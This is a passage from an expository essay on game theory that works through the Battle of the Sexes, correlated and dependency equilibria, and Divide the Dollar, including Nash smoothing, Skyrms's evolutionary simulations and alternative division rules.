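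The outcome is different in a large population whose members have no fixed roles. Suppose people in a town pair up at random, and each person has a habit of either insisting or conceding, whoever they meet. If 70% insist, insisting earns 0.6 on average and conceding 0.7, so some people switch to conceding. If 60% insist, insisting earns 0.8 and conceding 0.6, so some switch back. The share who insist settles at two-thirds, and five pairs in nine keep failing to coordinate because no individual can gain by changing their habit.

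This town could avoid miscoordination if people noticed some difference within each pair and acted on it. If the younger person in each pair conceded, every pair would meet, and even the youngest person in town, who would always concede, would get 1 instead of 2/3.

### Mixing without dice

People rarely choose a concert at random, and an indifferent player has no reason to pick one set of odds over another. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave mixed strategies a different interpretation, now known as *purification*. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows, so each makes a definite choice that the other cannot predict.

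To see how this works, suppose that Ann's mood on the night adds a small amount t to what she gets from going to Bach, whether or not Bob is there. Bob's mood does the same for Stravinsky. Each mood is equally likely to be anywhere between −h and h, and the two are independent. If Bob insists with probability s, Ann should insist whenever

2(1 − s) + t > s, or t > 3s − 2.

If Bob follows the same rule, s must equal the probability that a mood exceeds this cutoff. Solving for s gives

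s = (2 + h)/(3 + 2h).

When h is 0.1, each player insists whenever their mood is above about −0.03, which is 65.6% of the time. When h is 0.01, they insist 66.6% of the time. As the moods become negligible, this share approaches 2/3, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, although nobody randomises and almost nobody is ever indifferent. Harsanyi's purification theorem proved that mixed equilibria can arise in this way in almost all games.

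Purification removes the objection that people don't randomise, but it doesn't explain why Ann and Bob would play this equilibrium. When moods are small, there are still equilibria in which Ann always insists and Bob always concedes, or the reverse. The randomising equilibrium also remains unstable. With h at 0.1, if Ann thinks Bob has become one percentage point less likely to insist, her best reply is to insist 15 percentage points more often.

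Harsanyi also assumed that the players' private variations are independent. If one bad review could put both Ann and Bob off Stravinsky, each player's reluctance would be evidence of the other's, and multiplying their separate probabilities would no longer give the correct probability that they meet.

### Playing safe for the same payoff

Ann's *maximin* strategy is to insist with probability 1/3, which guarantees her security level of 2/3. Her equilibrium strategy is to insist twice as often, and it also pays 2/3, but only if Bob plays his equilibrium strategy.

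| Ann's expected payoff | If Bob goes to Bach | If Bob goes to Stravinsky | If Bob uses his equilibrium odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy (insist 2/3) | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Safe strategy (insist 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ann's safe strategy and her equilibrium strategy give her the same payoff. To see why, suppose she plays safe while Bob uses his equilibrium odds. Her payoff must equal her guaranteed level, because she gets that whatever Bob does. It must also equal her equilibrium payoff, because Bob's odds make all her choices equally good. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) builds on a proof that the two payoffs coincide under fairly general conditions when players put some probability on every action. In the general version of this game, both are ab/(a + b). Bob would also choose his equilibrium odds if he wanted to keep Ann's payoff as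 low as possible, so he can use them to punish her in repeated play.

Ann's equilibrium strategy pays more than 2/3 if Bob concedes more often than expected, but she has no particular reason to think he will, and if he always insists she gets only 1/3. She would therefore be taking a risk for nothing. The safe strategy also requires less knowledge. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, players need to know only their own payoffs to find it. Ann's equilibrium odds depend entirely on Bob's payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also observe that when a game has several equilibria, players who aim at different ones can both fall below their security levels. This happens when Ann and Bob both insist and get 0.

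Harsanyi thought players should choose maximin in what he called *unprofitable* games, where equilibrium play gives each player no more than maximin guarantees. Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a game of this kind in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). Ismail says in *Maximin equilibrium* (2014) that they did not know what to recommend but found maximin preferable. Aumann was firmer by 1985. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote him as writing that in such cases it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

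The Battle of the Sexes is not an unprofitable game, because either meeting gives both players more than 2/3. The argument for playing safe therefore applies only if the players cannot coordinate on a meeting, perhaps because they accept the symmetry argument. But if both play safe by insisting with probability 1/3, they are apart with probability 5/9, as before, but now usually because both concede. Either player could then get 4/3 by always insisting, so a player who expects the other to play safe should not play safe.

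Ismail shows that the case for maximin can also depend on options that nobody would use. His example adds one unattractive action for each player to a game like Aumann and Maschler's, and the same can be done with Ann and Bob. Suppose each can also stay at home for a payoff of 0, and anyone who goes out while the other stays at home gets slightly less than 0. Bob has no reason to stay at home if Ann might be at a concert. Yet Ann can no longer guarantee herself 2/3, and her safest choice is to stay at home. The payoffs from the mixed equilibrium (2/3) and the two meetings (2 and 1) don't change. Ismail's remedy is to consider only the worst that could happen when the other player either keeps to an agreement or breaks it for gain.

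In experiments, people have followed neither equilibrium nor maximin closely. Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two games in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, and neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* reports an experiment with two actions per player in which people could choose their own probabilities, and these differed greatly from both predictions. Their average choices fitted a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. These were not Battle of the Sexes games. The $10 version of Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment was one, and people insisted almost twice as often as the one third of the time that maximin play would have required.

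### What a shared coin adds

Ann and Bob can do far better if they both see the same coin. They go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails, so they always meet, and each expects a payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Neither wants to go to the other concert after seeing the result. If the coin lands tails, Ann would have preferred heads, but she knows Bob is going to Stravinsky and she will get 0 if she doesn't join him. Aumann uses this game, with the same payoffs, as an example in his 1987 paper.

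If Ann and Bob each flip a private coin to choose a concert, they will sometimes miss each other, whatever the coins' odds, as long as each sometimes picks Bach and sometimes Stravinsky. Players who choose independently can avoid this only by both going to the same concert every time, and then one of them always concedes. A shared coin lets them take turns without missing each other, because each can infer from it where the other will go. Any event that both can see would work as well.

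The plan requires each player to expect the other to follow the coin. If Bob ignores it and always goes to Stravinsky, Ann should ignore it too.

The coin is a simple case of *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain that his main interest at the time was in players who base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races. The idea is easiest to picture with a mediator:

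1. The mediator draws a pair of actions at random, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The mediator tells each player only their own action.
3. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given what they have been told and assuming that the other obeys.

With the shared coin, it makes no difference that the mediator instructs the players separately, because each can work out the other's instruction. Separate instructions can matter in other games, such as Aumann's example of *chicken*, in which each player can hold firm or yield. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will yield too, and expects 4 from obeying and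 3.5 from holding firm. Each player gets 5 on average, more than the 4⅔ they get from randomising independently. If they could see each other's instructions, the plan would fail, because a player told to yield would hold firm on seeing that the other had also been told to yield.

The signal does not have to be perfectly reliable either. Suppose Ann and Bob each misread the coin 10% of the time, independently. They then meet 82% of the time and each expect a payoff of 1.23. When Ann reads the coin as tails, she should go to Stravinsky if there is at least a 2/3 chance that Bob has also read it as tails. That condition holds until each player's error rate reaches about 21%.

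### How often a signal can keep them apart

Correlation could in principle also make things worse, if a mediator often sent Ann and Bob to different concerts. To see how much worse, let B be the probability that the mediator sends both to Bach, and S the probability that it sends both to Stravinsky. Let I be the probability that both are told to insist, and C the probability that both are told to concede. Each instruction limits these probabilities.

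| Instruction | The player is willing to obey if |
|---|---|
| Ann to go to Bach | 2B ≥ I |
| Ann to go to Stravinsky | S ≥ 2C |
| Bob to go to Bach | B ≥ 2C |
| Bob to go to Stravinsky | 2S ≥ I |

In the top row, the mediator tells Ann to go to Bach, and Bob is either there too, with weight B, or at Stravinsky, with weight I. She earns 2 by obeying in the first case and 1 by switching in the second.

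These conditions imply that I is at most twice the smaller of B and S, and that C is at most half of it. The chance of being apart, I + C, is therefore at most 2.5 times the smaller of B and S, and so at most 1.25 times the chance of meeting, which limits it to 5/9. The mixed equilibrium reaches this limit, with all four conditions holding as equalities. So under any signal that the players would willingly obey, they are apart no more often than when they randomise independently.

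The same limit applies without a mediator. Aumann proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if each player does what is best given their information, and if their beliefs differ only because their information does. In his account nobody needs to randomise, because the probabilities describe what each player doesn't know about the other. Two players who meet these conditions therefore cannot be apart more than 5/9 of the time on average. The couple in the previous section who both insisted with certainty were just as rational, but each was sure of something the other knew to be false, and no difference in information could have led them there from shared beliefs. For Ann and Bob to stay apart every time without such a disagreement, something else in the account has to change. Dependency equilibrium, for example, drops the assumption that Ann's expectations about Bob stay the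 same when she considers going elsewhere.

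## Divide the Dollar and the equilibrium in which both demand everything

In Divide the Dollar, two players who each demand the whole dollar are certain to get nothing, even though each knows exactly what the other is demanding. Neither could do better by changing only their own demand.

Ann and Bob each write down a share of a dollar without seeing what the other writes. Each gets the share they asked for if the two add up to a dollar or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, describe the same game with a cake and a referee, who eats the cake if the players ask for more than the whole cake between them.

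Divide the Dollar is a simple case of the demand game that Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, devised as a model of negotiation. Nash's players first commit to threats, which they will carry out if they fail to agree, and then make demands at the same time.

The game leaves out the talking and bluffing of real bargaining, but Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, explains why it can still be a fair summary. If bargainers lose nothing by waiting until a deadline, the only part of each one's strategy that matters is the smallest share they will accept by then. The two bargainers' smallest acceptable shares determine the outcome just as demands do in the game.

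### Every exact split is an equilibrium

Suppose Ann demands 60 cents and Bob 40. Ann would get less if she asked for less, and nothing if she asked for more, because the total would exceed a dollar. The same is true for Bob, so neither wants to change their demand. This reasoning applies to any two demands that add up to exactly a dollar, even if Ann demands all of it and Bob demands nothing. Bob would still get nothing if he asked for more, because the total would then exceed a dollar.

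None of these splits is Pareto-inferior, since one player can get more only if the other gets less. As with the two concerts, Ann and Bob have to settle on one of several stable outcomes that they rank differently. But now they can both ask for half, an option the concerts didn't offer.

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report that people who play Divide the Dollar in experiments always split it equally. They add that rational-choice theory can't explain this, because a 90–10 split is also an equilibrium.

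### The only wasteful equilibrium without randomising

Let Ann demand x and Bob demand y, each between nothing and the whole dollar. Money can go to waste in two ways.

- **The demands add up to less than a dollar.** Ann could raise her demand to 1 − y and still get it, so this is not an equilibrium.
- **The demands add up to more than a dollar.** Both get nothing. If y is less than 1, Ann could ask for 1 − y instead and get it. She has no such option only if Bob demands the whole dollar. By the same argument, Bob has no such option only if Ann demands the whole dollar.

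The only candidate left is for both to demand everything, and this is an equilibrium. If Bob demands the whole dollar, Ann gets nothing whatever she demands, because any positive demand takes the total over a dollar and a demand of zero gets her zero.

In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) state that every equilibrium of Nash's general game is likewise efficient, except the one in which each player demands the most they could ever get. If Divide the Dollar allowed demands above a dollar, any two demands of a dollar or more would also be an equilibrium, and both players would still get nothing.

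Players can also lose the dollar by guessing each other's choices wrongly, as Ann and Bob did when both insisted on their own concert. In an example from Alexander and Skyrms, Jack demands 90% because he expects Jill to ask for 10%, while she demands 75% because she expects him to ask for 25%. Either would demand less if they knew what the other was demanding. But when both demand everything, neither has a reason to demand less, even if both guessed correctly.

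### Insisting on everything and insisting on Bach

The two games are easier to compare if Ann and Bob can demand only one-third, two-thirds or all of the dollar. This table gives their payoffs in thirds of a dollar.

| | Bob demands 1/3 | Bob demands 2/3 | Bob demands everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann demands 1/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann demands 2/3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann demands everything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

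The four cells at the top left are almost the Battle of the Sexes. Demanding two-thirds corresponds to insisting, and demanding one-third corresponds to conceding. The only difference is that each player gets 1 instead of 0 when both concede. Demanding everything has no counterpart in the Battle of the Sexes.

In these four outcomes both players get nothing, but their chances of escape are very different:

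| Outcome | Each player's payoff now | The most either could get by switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their favourite concert | 0 | 1 |
| Both concede and go to the other's favourite | 0 | 2 |
| Both demand two-thirds | 0 | 1 |
| Both demand everything | 0 | 0 |

Ann can still get something by going along when Bob insists on Stravinsky or demands two-thirds of the dollar, but if he demands the whole dollar, she gets nothing whatever she does.

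A player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium can't be below their security level, the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does, because they could switch to their safe strategy and get more. In the Battle of the Sexes, each player can guarantee 2/3 by randomising, so no Nash equilibrium can leave them with 0. In Divide the Dollar, the security level is 0 even with randomising, since the other player may demand everything.

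If both players insist on their own concert in the Battle of the Sexes, Ann gets nothing, but she can't blame only Bob, because she would have got 1 by giving way. If both demand the whole dollar in Divide the Dollar, no other demand would have got Ann anything, and the same is true for Bob. This explains why neither gains by changing, but it doesn't explain why they demanded everything. Asking for half would have been just as good for Ann, given Bob's demand.

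### How easily it breaks

When both players demand everything, neither would lose money by changing their demand, as they would in a 60–40 split. Ann could demand zero, which would give Bob the dollar at no cost to her. If she cared even slightly about his winnings, she would prefer to do that, and both demanding everything would no longer be an equilibrium.

Purely selfish players also have a reason to avoid demanding everything, which pays only if the other player asks for nothing. One action *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. First, asking for half weakly dominates asking for nothing, which never pays. Second, once Ann has ruled out that Bob will ask for nothing, demanding everything can't pay her either, so asking for half weakly dominates that too. If the rules require a demand of at least one cent, the second step is enough.

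The equilibrium also depends on Ann being certain of Bob's demand. Suppose that one time in a hundred his hand slips and he writes down a random amount between nothing and a dollar. If Ann demands x, the chance that their demands are compatible is 0.01(1 − x), so her expected payoff is

0.01 × x(1 − x).

Ann's expected payoff is zero if she demands everything and highest, at a quarter of a cent, if she demands half. Selten's *trembling-hand perfection* uses small mistakes like Bob's to test equilibria. Demanding everything would remain Ann's best choice only if at least half of Bob's slips were demands for exactly nothing, with the rest still spread evenly between nothing and a dollar. But a 60–40 split easily survives the random slips, because Ann would risk her 60 cents by asking for more.

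A quarter of a cent is a small incentive, and Ann's demand for half would fail 199 times out of 200, so someone learning from experience could take a long time to discover that it pays. But two people who keep getting nothing in real life probably aren't in this equilibrium, because each would have to be sure that the other will never leave them a cent.

### Nash's smoothing

Nash used small uncertainties to choose among the splits that add up to exactly a dollar. Suppose demands totalling slightly more than a dollar may still succeed, perhaps because nobody knows exactly how much money there is. Let h(t) be the chance that demands adding up to t succeed. It is 1 when t is a dollar or less, then falls smoothly and quickly towards 0. If Ann demands x and Bob demands y, their expected payoffs are x·h(x + y) and y·h(x + y).

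If Ann asks for one cent more, she gains a cent when the demands succeed, but she slightly increases the risk of losing her whole share. In equilibrium the two effects must balance. Bob's extra cent is worth as much as Ann's and adds the same risk, so the effects can balance for both players only if both have the same amount to lose. In symbols, with h′ for the rate at which h changes, the conditions are

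h + x·h′ = 0 and h + y·h′ = 0,

which give x = y.

In Duman and Trockel's paper, demands totalling t dollars, where t is above 1, succeed with probability h(t) = exp(−(t − 1)²/ε), and a smaller ε means less smoothing. When ε is 0.01, demands totalling $1.05 succeed 78% of the time and demands totalling $1.20 about 2% of the time. In the only equilibrium, each player asks for about 50.5 cents and gets it 99% of the time. As ε shrinks towards zero, the demands approach 50 cents.

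Smoothing also removes the equilibrium in which both demand everything. If Bob demands the whole dollar in this example, Ann's best demand is about 7 cents, which she gets 61% of the time.

In Nash's general game, where payoffs need not be money, smoothing selects the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains. If the players divide a dollar and one gets x, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when each gets half.

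Some ways of smoothing the game leave unequal splits as equilibria too. If the chance of success fell in a straight line from 1 at a dollar to 0 at $1.10, every split that gave both players at least 10 cents would still be an equilibrium. Only the equal split has an equilibrium close to it under every one of Nash's smoothings. Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics but wrote, "we fail to see why it is relevant" (quoted in Duman and Trockel).

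Duman and Trockel object more specifically that Nash's equal split is no more stable than other splits, and that the symmetry of his result comes from the symmetry of his smoothing. They define other families of smoothings, each of which selects a different split in the same way. To give Ann two-thirds, for example, they multiply her demand by h to the power 3/4 and Bob's by h to the power 3/2, so that excessive demands reduce his payoff by a larger proportion than hers.

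That is true, but equal smoothing is more natural here than unequal smoothing. If h is the chance that there is enough money for both demands, it has to be the same for both players. Unequal smoothing needs a reason why the same overshoot would hurt Bob more than Ann.

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) applies a similar idea to a different game. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to break down. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and therefore less reason to be tough, so the two end up with equal shares.

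Equal shares can still be wasteful. In Rasmusen's first example, if Ann chooses toughness a and the other player chooses b, Ann gets a/(a + b) of the dollar unless the talks fail, which happens with probability (a + b)/12. In the only equilibrium, both choose a toughness of 3 and the talks fail half the time. Each expects 25 cents, although each could expect nearly 50 if both chose a toughness close to zero. Either player would lose by softening alone, so this bad equilibrium is much firmer than the one in which both demand everything. In other versions of Rasmusen's game, where the risk rises more steeply with toughness, the chance of breakdown in equilibrium can be as small as one likes.

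### Greedy and modest people

Divide the Dollar has many more wasteful equilibria if players can randomise. Rasmusen's examples include one in which both players randomise between demanding 30 and 70 cents, and another in which they pick from the whole range between those amounts. The same waste can occur without anyone randomising if people in a town habitually demand different amounts and pair up by chance.

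Suppose that some people in the town always demand g, which is more than half, and the rest always demand 1 − g. Call them greedy and modest. Modest people always get 1 − g, whoever they meet. Greedy people get g from a modest partner and nothing from another greedy one. If a share m of the town is modest, the two habits pay equally when

g × m = 1 − g, or m = (1 − g)/g.

Everyone then earns 1 − g on average, so each pair earns 2(1 − g) of the dollar and wastes the remaining 2g − 1.

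When g = 2/3, half the town is greedy and everyone averages one-third of a dollar. In a quarter of all pairs, both people are greedy and lose the whole dollar. In another quarter, both are modest and leave a third of it unclaimed. Together these losses come to a third of the money.

A newcomer who asks for half gets 50 cents from modest people and nothing from greedy ones, so she averages 25 cents while everyone else averages 33. No other demand would do better than the existing two. Asking for less than a third always succeeds but brings in less. A demand between one-third and two-thirds succeeds only with modest partners, who would also have accepted two-thirds. Anything above two-thirds always fails.

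| Greedy demand (g) | Modest share of the town | Everyone's average | Newcomer's average if she asks for half | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 80% |

As g approaches 1, modest people disappear, and the town approaches the equilibrium in which everyone demands everything. But in all the towns in the table, a newcomer who asks for half earns less than her neighbours, so they have a reason not to copy her. The mixture also recovers from small disturbances, for the same reason that the town in which two-thirds of people insist on their favourite concert does.

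Two people who bargain only once may also clash in this way. Crawford describes experiments from the late 1970s and early 1980s by Alvin Roth and his collaborators, in which pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a personal prize, typically $20 for one player and $5 for the other. When both players knew both prizes, they had two plausible ideas of a fair split. They could take 50 tickets each, or give 80 to the player with the $5 prize, so that each would win $4 on average.

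Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Disagreement was most common when the players knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness, or were unsure what the other knew. Roth explained this by supposing that each bargainer randomises between the demands that fit the competing ideas. With these prizes, the $5 player would demand 80 tickets with probability 3/5, and the $20 player would demand 50 with probability 3/8, so together they would ask for too much 22.5% of the time. Roth's model predicted rates close to those in the experiments, although a later, more comprehensive experiment raised doubts about the model.

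### How often populations end up wasteful

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied whether a town where people copy whatever works will end up with equal shares or with a mix of greedy and modest demands. This was part of his attempt to explain where our sense of justice comes from.

Skyrms used a model called the *replicator dynamics*, in which people from a very large population meet at random and each habit of demanding a certain share spreads in proportion to how much it earns compared with the average. The spread can represent biological reproduction or people imitating success. If everyone demands half, the habit is secure, because a newcomer who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less. No other single demand is secure in this way. But a population that starts with many different habits may settle into a mixture of demands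 instead of everyone coming to demand half.

Alexander and Skyrms ran the model 100,000 times with ten dimes to divide, starting from a random mix of demands each time. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Where the population settled | Number of runs | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 dimes | 62,209 | 0% |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 | 20% |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 | 40% |
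| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 | 60% |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 | 80% |
| Some demand 0, others 10 | 0 | 100% |

The exact mixture of one-third and two-thirds can't occur here, because ten dimes don't divide into thirds. The last row amounts to the equilibrium in which everyone demands everything, because people who demand nothing earn nothing and die out. It never occurred. The mixtures closest to equal division were the most common, but nearly 38% of populations ended up in a wasteful mixture. Averaged over all runs, about a tenth of the money went to waste. With coarser or finer divisions of the dollar, the share of populations that reached equal division stayed between 57% and 63%.

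A population can leave a wasteful mixture if enough people experiment at the same time. The economist Peyton Young proved that if experiments are rare enough, the population will spend almost all its time at equal division in the long run, but the long run may be very long. Suppose 10,000 people are in the mixture of 4 and 6 dimes. Those who ask for 4 always get it, so asking for 5 earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. It succeeds with the two-thirds of people who ask for 4. To bring the total above 80%, at least 1,334 of the people who ask for 6 would have to switch to 5 at once. Alexander and Skyrms use this example and find the explanation "less than compelling".

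### Who meets whom

In his book, Skyrms found a quicker way out of the mixture by assuming that people tend to meet others with the same habit. Suppose one-fifth of each person's meetings are with their own kind and the rest are random. In the town with demands of one-third and two-thirds, greedy people initially meet each other more often and get nothing, so their share of the town falls from 50% to 37.5%. A newcomer who asks for half meets someone like herself 20% of the time and a modest person 50% of the time, so she averages 35 cents. That is more than the 33 cents everyone else earns, so her habit spreads. In Skyrms's simulations, the wasteful mixture practically disappeared at this level of correlation.

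D'Arms and colleagues ask why everyone should tend to meet their own kind. People who ask for half gain from meeting each other, but the modest have no reason to care whom they meet, and the greedy do best to avoid each other. If only those who ask for half seek out their own kind, the greedy still make up 50% of the town. The newcomer then meets modest people 40% of the time and averages 30 cents, which is too little. When D'Arms and colleagues simulated this, the wasteful mixture returned. When the greedy also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to the mixture grew by about 67%. It grew by about another 13% when choosing partners lowered a player's payoff, a loss modest people don't incur.

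Alexander and Skyrms place 10,000 people on a square grid, which avoids assuming that people seek out their own kind. Each person bargains with their eight neighbours, then copies the most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than they did. More than 99.5% of populations reached equal division, in about 16 rounds on average. The few that failed had all started with fewer than seventeen people who asked for half.

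Equal division spreads because a patch of people who each ask for 5 dimes grows at its edge. Even in the best position, a greedy person at the edge earns 6 dimes from each of five modest neighbours and nothing from the three across the border, for a total of 30. The person opposite, who asks for half, earns 35, and those further inside the patch earn 40. People at the border therefore copy the equal split, and the patch grows. When each person instead played eight people drawn at random each round, only about 70% of populations reached equal division, so keeping the neighbours fixed made equal division more common.

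This answers part of D'Arms and colleagues' objection, since neighbours become alike simply by copying each other. But it doesn't help when greedy people can leave their neighbourhood to look for modest partners.

It is also unclear how many real situations resemble Divide the Dollar. D'Arms and colleagues suggest that the referee could stand for a damaging fight, or for food that spoils while people argue. But such disputes usually arise between people who know each other, so there is reason to doubt that they meet at random. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, find it hard to believe that our ancestors made simultaneous bids and lost everything if they asked for too much. They also point out that most theories of justice don't always call for equal shares, for example when one person has done more of the work.

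Barrett and colleagues add a technical problem. In Skyrms's model each person always makes the same demand, but someone could instead toss a coin each time to choose between demanding one-third and two-thirds. If everyone does this, they average a third of a dollar, while a newcomer who always asks for half averages only a quarter. A population of coin-tossers is therefore as secure against newcomers as one in which everyone asks for half. Barrett and colleagues leave open which of the two is more likely to evolve.

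They also offer a simpler explanation for equal splits in the laboratory. People may think "the other player is just like me" and assume that both will make the same demand, in which case half is the most each can get. Skyrms replies in *Reply to critics* (1999) that the game has quite general significance for social exchange, and that the replicator dynamics make sense as a model of imitation. These objections don't affect the arithmetic of the mixture, only how often we should expect real groups to fall into it, and the simulations alone can't settle that.

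### Rules that lead to equal division

Another way to avoid waste is to change what happens when players ask for too much. *Three Solutions to Divide the Dollar* (Brams and Taylor, 1991), a working paper developed into a 1994 article, proposes new rules under which each player ends up with half.

Under one of their rules, if the demands total more than a dollar, the player with the lower demand gets that amount and the other gets what is left. If the demands are equal, the players split the dollar.

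Suppose both players start by demanding everything. Each now gets 50 cents instead of nothing, but Ann can do better by asking for 99 cents, which leaves Bob with one. He can then ask for 98 cents and leave her with two. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until their demands are close to 50 cents. When both ask for 50 cents, neither gains by asking for more, because the other would be paid 50 cents first, leaving 50.

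The rule also removes the unequal splits. If Ann demands 60 cents and Bob 40, Bob can raise his demand to 59 and get all of it, because his demand is still lower than Ann's. If players can name any fraction of a cent, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to demand 50 cents. If they must name whole cents, one or both may demand 51 in equilibrium, but each still gets 50.

Another of Brams and Taylor's solutions adds a second stage, after the players have seen each other's demands.

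Paying the lower demand first can reward a player for being only slightly less greedy. If Ann asks for 99 cents and Bob for 98, he gets 98. In 2001, Nejat Anbarci proposed a rule that avoids this by making both players give something up. As Rasmusen describes it, the rule scales back the larger demand the most. Each player takes the same proportional cut that their demand would impose on the other. If x and y add up to more than a dollar, Ann gets x(1 − x)/y and Bob gets y(1 − y)/x.

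If Ann demands 99 cents and Bob demands 98, she now gets about one cent and he gets about two. If both demand everything, they get nothing, as in the original game. But if Bob demands everything and Ann asks for half, she gets 25 cents, so demanding everything is no longer a best reply to his demand.

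## When every alternative is expected to meet the worst reply

When Ann and Bob both demand the whole dollar, neither can gain by changing their demand while the other's stays the same. But if they are at different concerts, either can gain by switching if the other stays put. Staying apart can therefore be stable in the Battle of the Sexes only if Ann expects that Bob would also switch if she did.

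This doesn't require Ann to think she can influence Bob's choice. Someone who gets a stomach ache after a dinner party has reason to think the other guests have one too, although nobody's stomach affects anybody else's. Similarly, Ann might think she and Bob are so alike that if she feels like insisting, he probably does too. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposed an equilibrium concept for players who treat their own choices as evidence about each other's.

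### The definition

In a Nash equilibrium, each player has their own odds, and multiplying them gives the probability of each outcome. A *dependency equilibrium* instead starts with a probability for each combination of actions, so the two choices can go together in any pattern. Write P(b | a) for the probability that Bob does b given that Ann does a. For every action a that Ann sometimes takes, and every alternative a′, the definition requires that

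Σ P(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where each sum runs over Bob's actions. The same must hold for Bob with the roles reversed. In words, Ann works out what each action is worth from what Bob would probably be doing if she took it, and she only ever takes actions that come out best.

Nash, correlated and dependency equilibria differ in the odds that Ann uses for Bob:

| Concept | Bob's odds when Ann considers a | Bob's odds when she considers switching to a′ |
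|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | P(b) | P(b) |
| Correlated equilibrium | P(b given a) | P(b given a) |
| Dependency equilibrium | P(b given a) | P(b given a′) |

In a correlated equilibrium, Ann learns something about what Bob will do from her instruction, and she keeps the same expectations of him when she considers disobeying it. In a dependency equilibrium, her expectations of Bob change with the action she considers. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus observe in their undated manuscript *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that the formulas for the two equilibria differ by a single prime mark.

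If Ann never takes an action, the probability of Bob's choice given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that converges to the one in question and gives every combination of actions a positive probability at each step. The inequality has to hold between the limits of the expected payoffs. The sequence can be thought of as the players making small mistakes that become ever rarer. These mistakes determine what Ann would expect of Bob if she did something she never does.

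Suppose Ann and Bob always meet at Bach, where Bob gets 1. Going to Stravinsky would be worth no more than that to him if he thinks Ann would be there at most half the time. In a suitable sequence, it is much rarer for both players to slip than for just one, so if Bob slips, Ann is almost certainly still at Bach. Meeting at Bach is therefore a dependency equilibrium. *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) gives explicit sequences of this kind for every game with two players and two actions each, and so proves that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is also a dependency equilibrium.

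### Solving the game

As before, let B and S be the probabilities that both players are at Bach and that both are at Stravinsky, I the probability that both insist, and C the probability that both concede. The expected payoffs are:

| Action | Expected payoff given that action |
|---|---|
| Ann goes to Bach | 2B/(B + I) |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | S/(S + C) |
| Bob goes to Bach | B/(B + C) |
| Bob goes to Stravinsky | 2S/(S + I) |

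If Ann sometimes goes to each concert, the two must be worth the same to her, since otherwise she would sometimes be taking the worse action. The same is true for Bob. Setting each player's two payoffs equal and multiplying out gives

BS + 2BC = SI and BS + 2SC = BI.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(B − S)(I + 2C) = 0.

Probabilities can't be negative, so either B equals S, or I and C are both zero. In the second case the first equation becomes BS = 0, so the players always meet at Bach or always meet at Stravinsky. In the first case, call the shared value x. If x is positive, both equations reduce to I = x + 2C. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, this leaves

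- both at Bach: x;
- both at Stravinsky: x;
- both insist: 2/3 − x;
- both concede: 1/3 − x.

Spohn gives this family for the game, with x anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Ann goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and expects 2x ÷ (2/3) = 3x there. She goes to Stravinsky with probability 1/3 and expects x ÷ (1/3) = 3x there. Bob also expects 3x from each concert.

| x | Both at Bach | Both at Stravinsky | Both insist | Both concede | Chance of being apart | Each player's payoff |
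|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 0 |
| 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 78% | 1/3 |
| 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 56% | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 33% | 1 |

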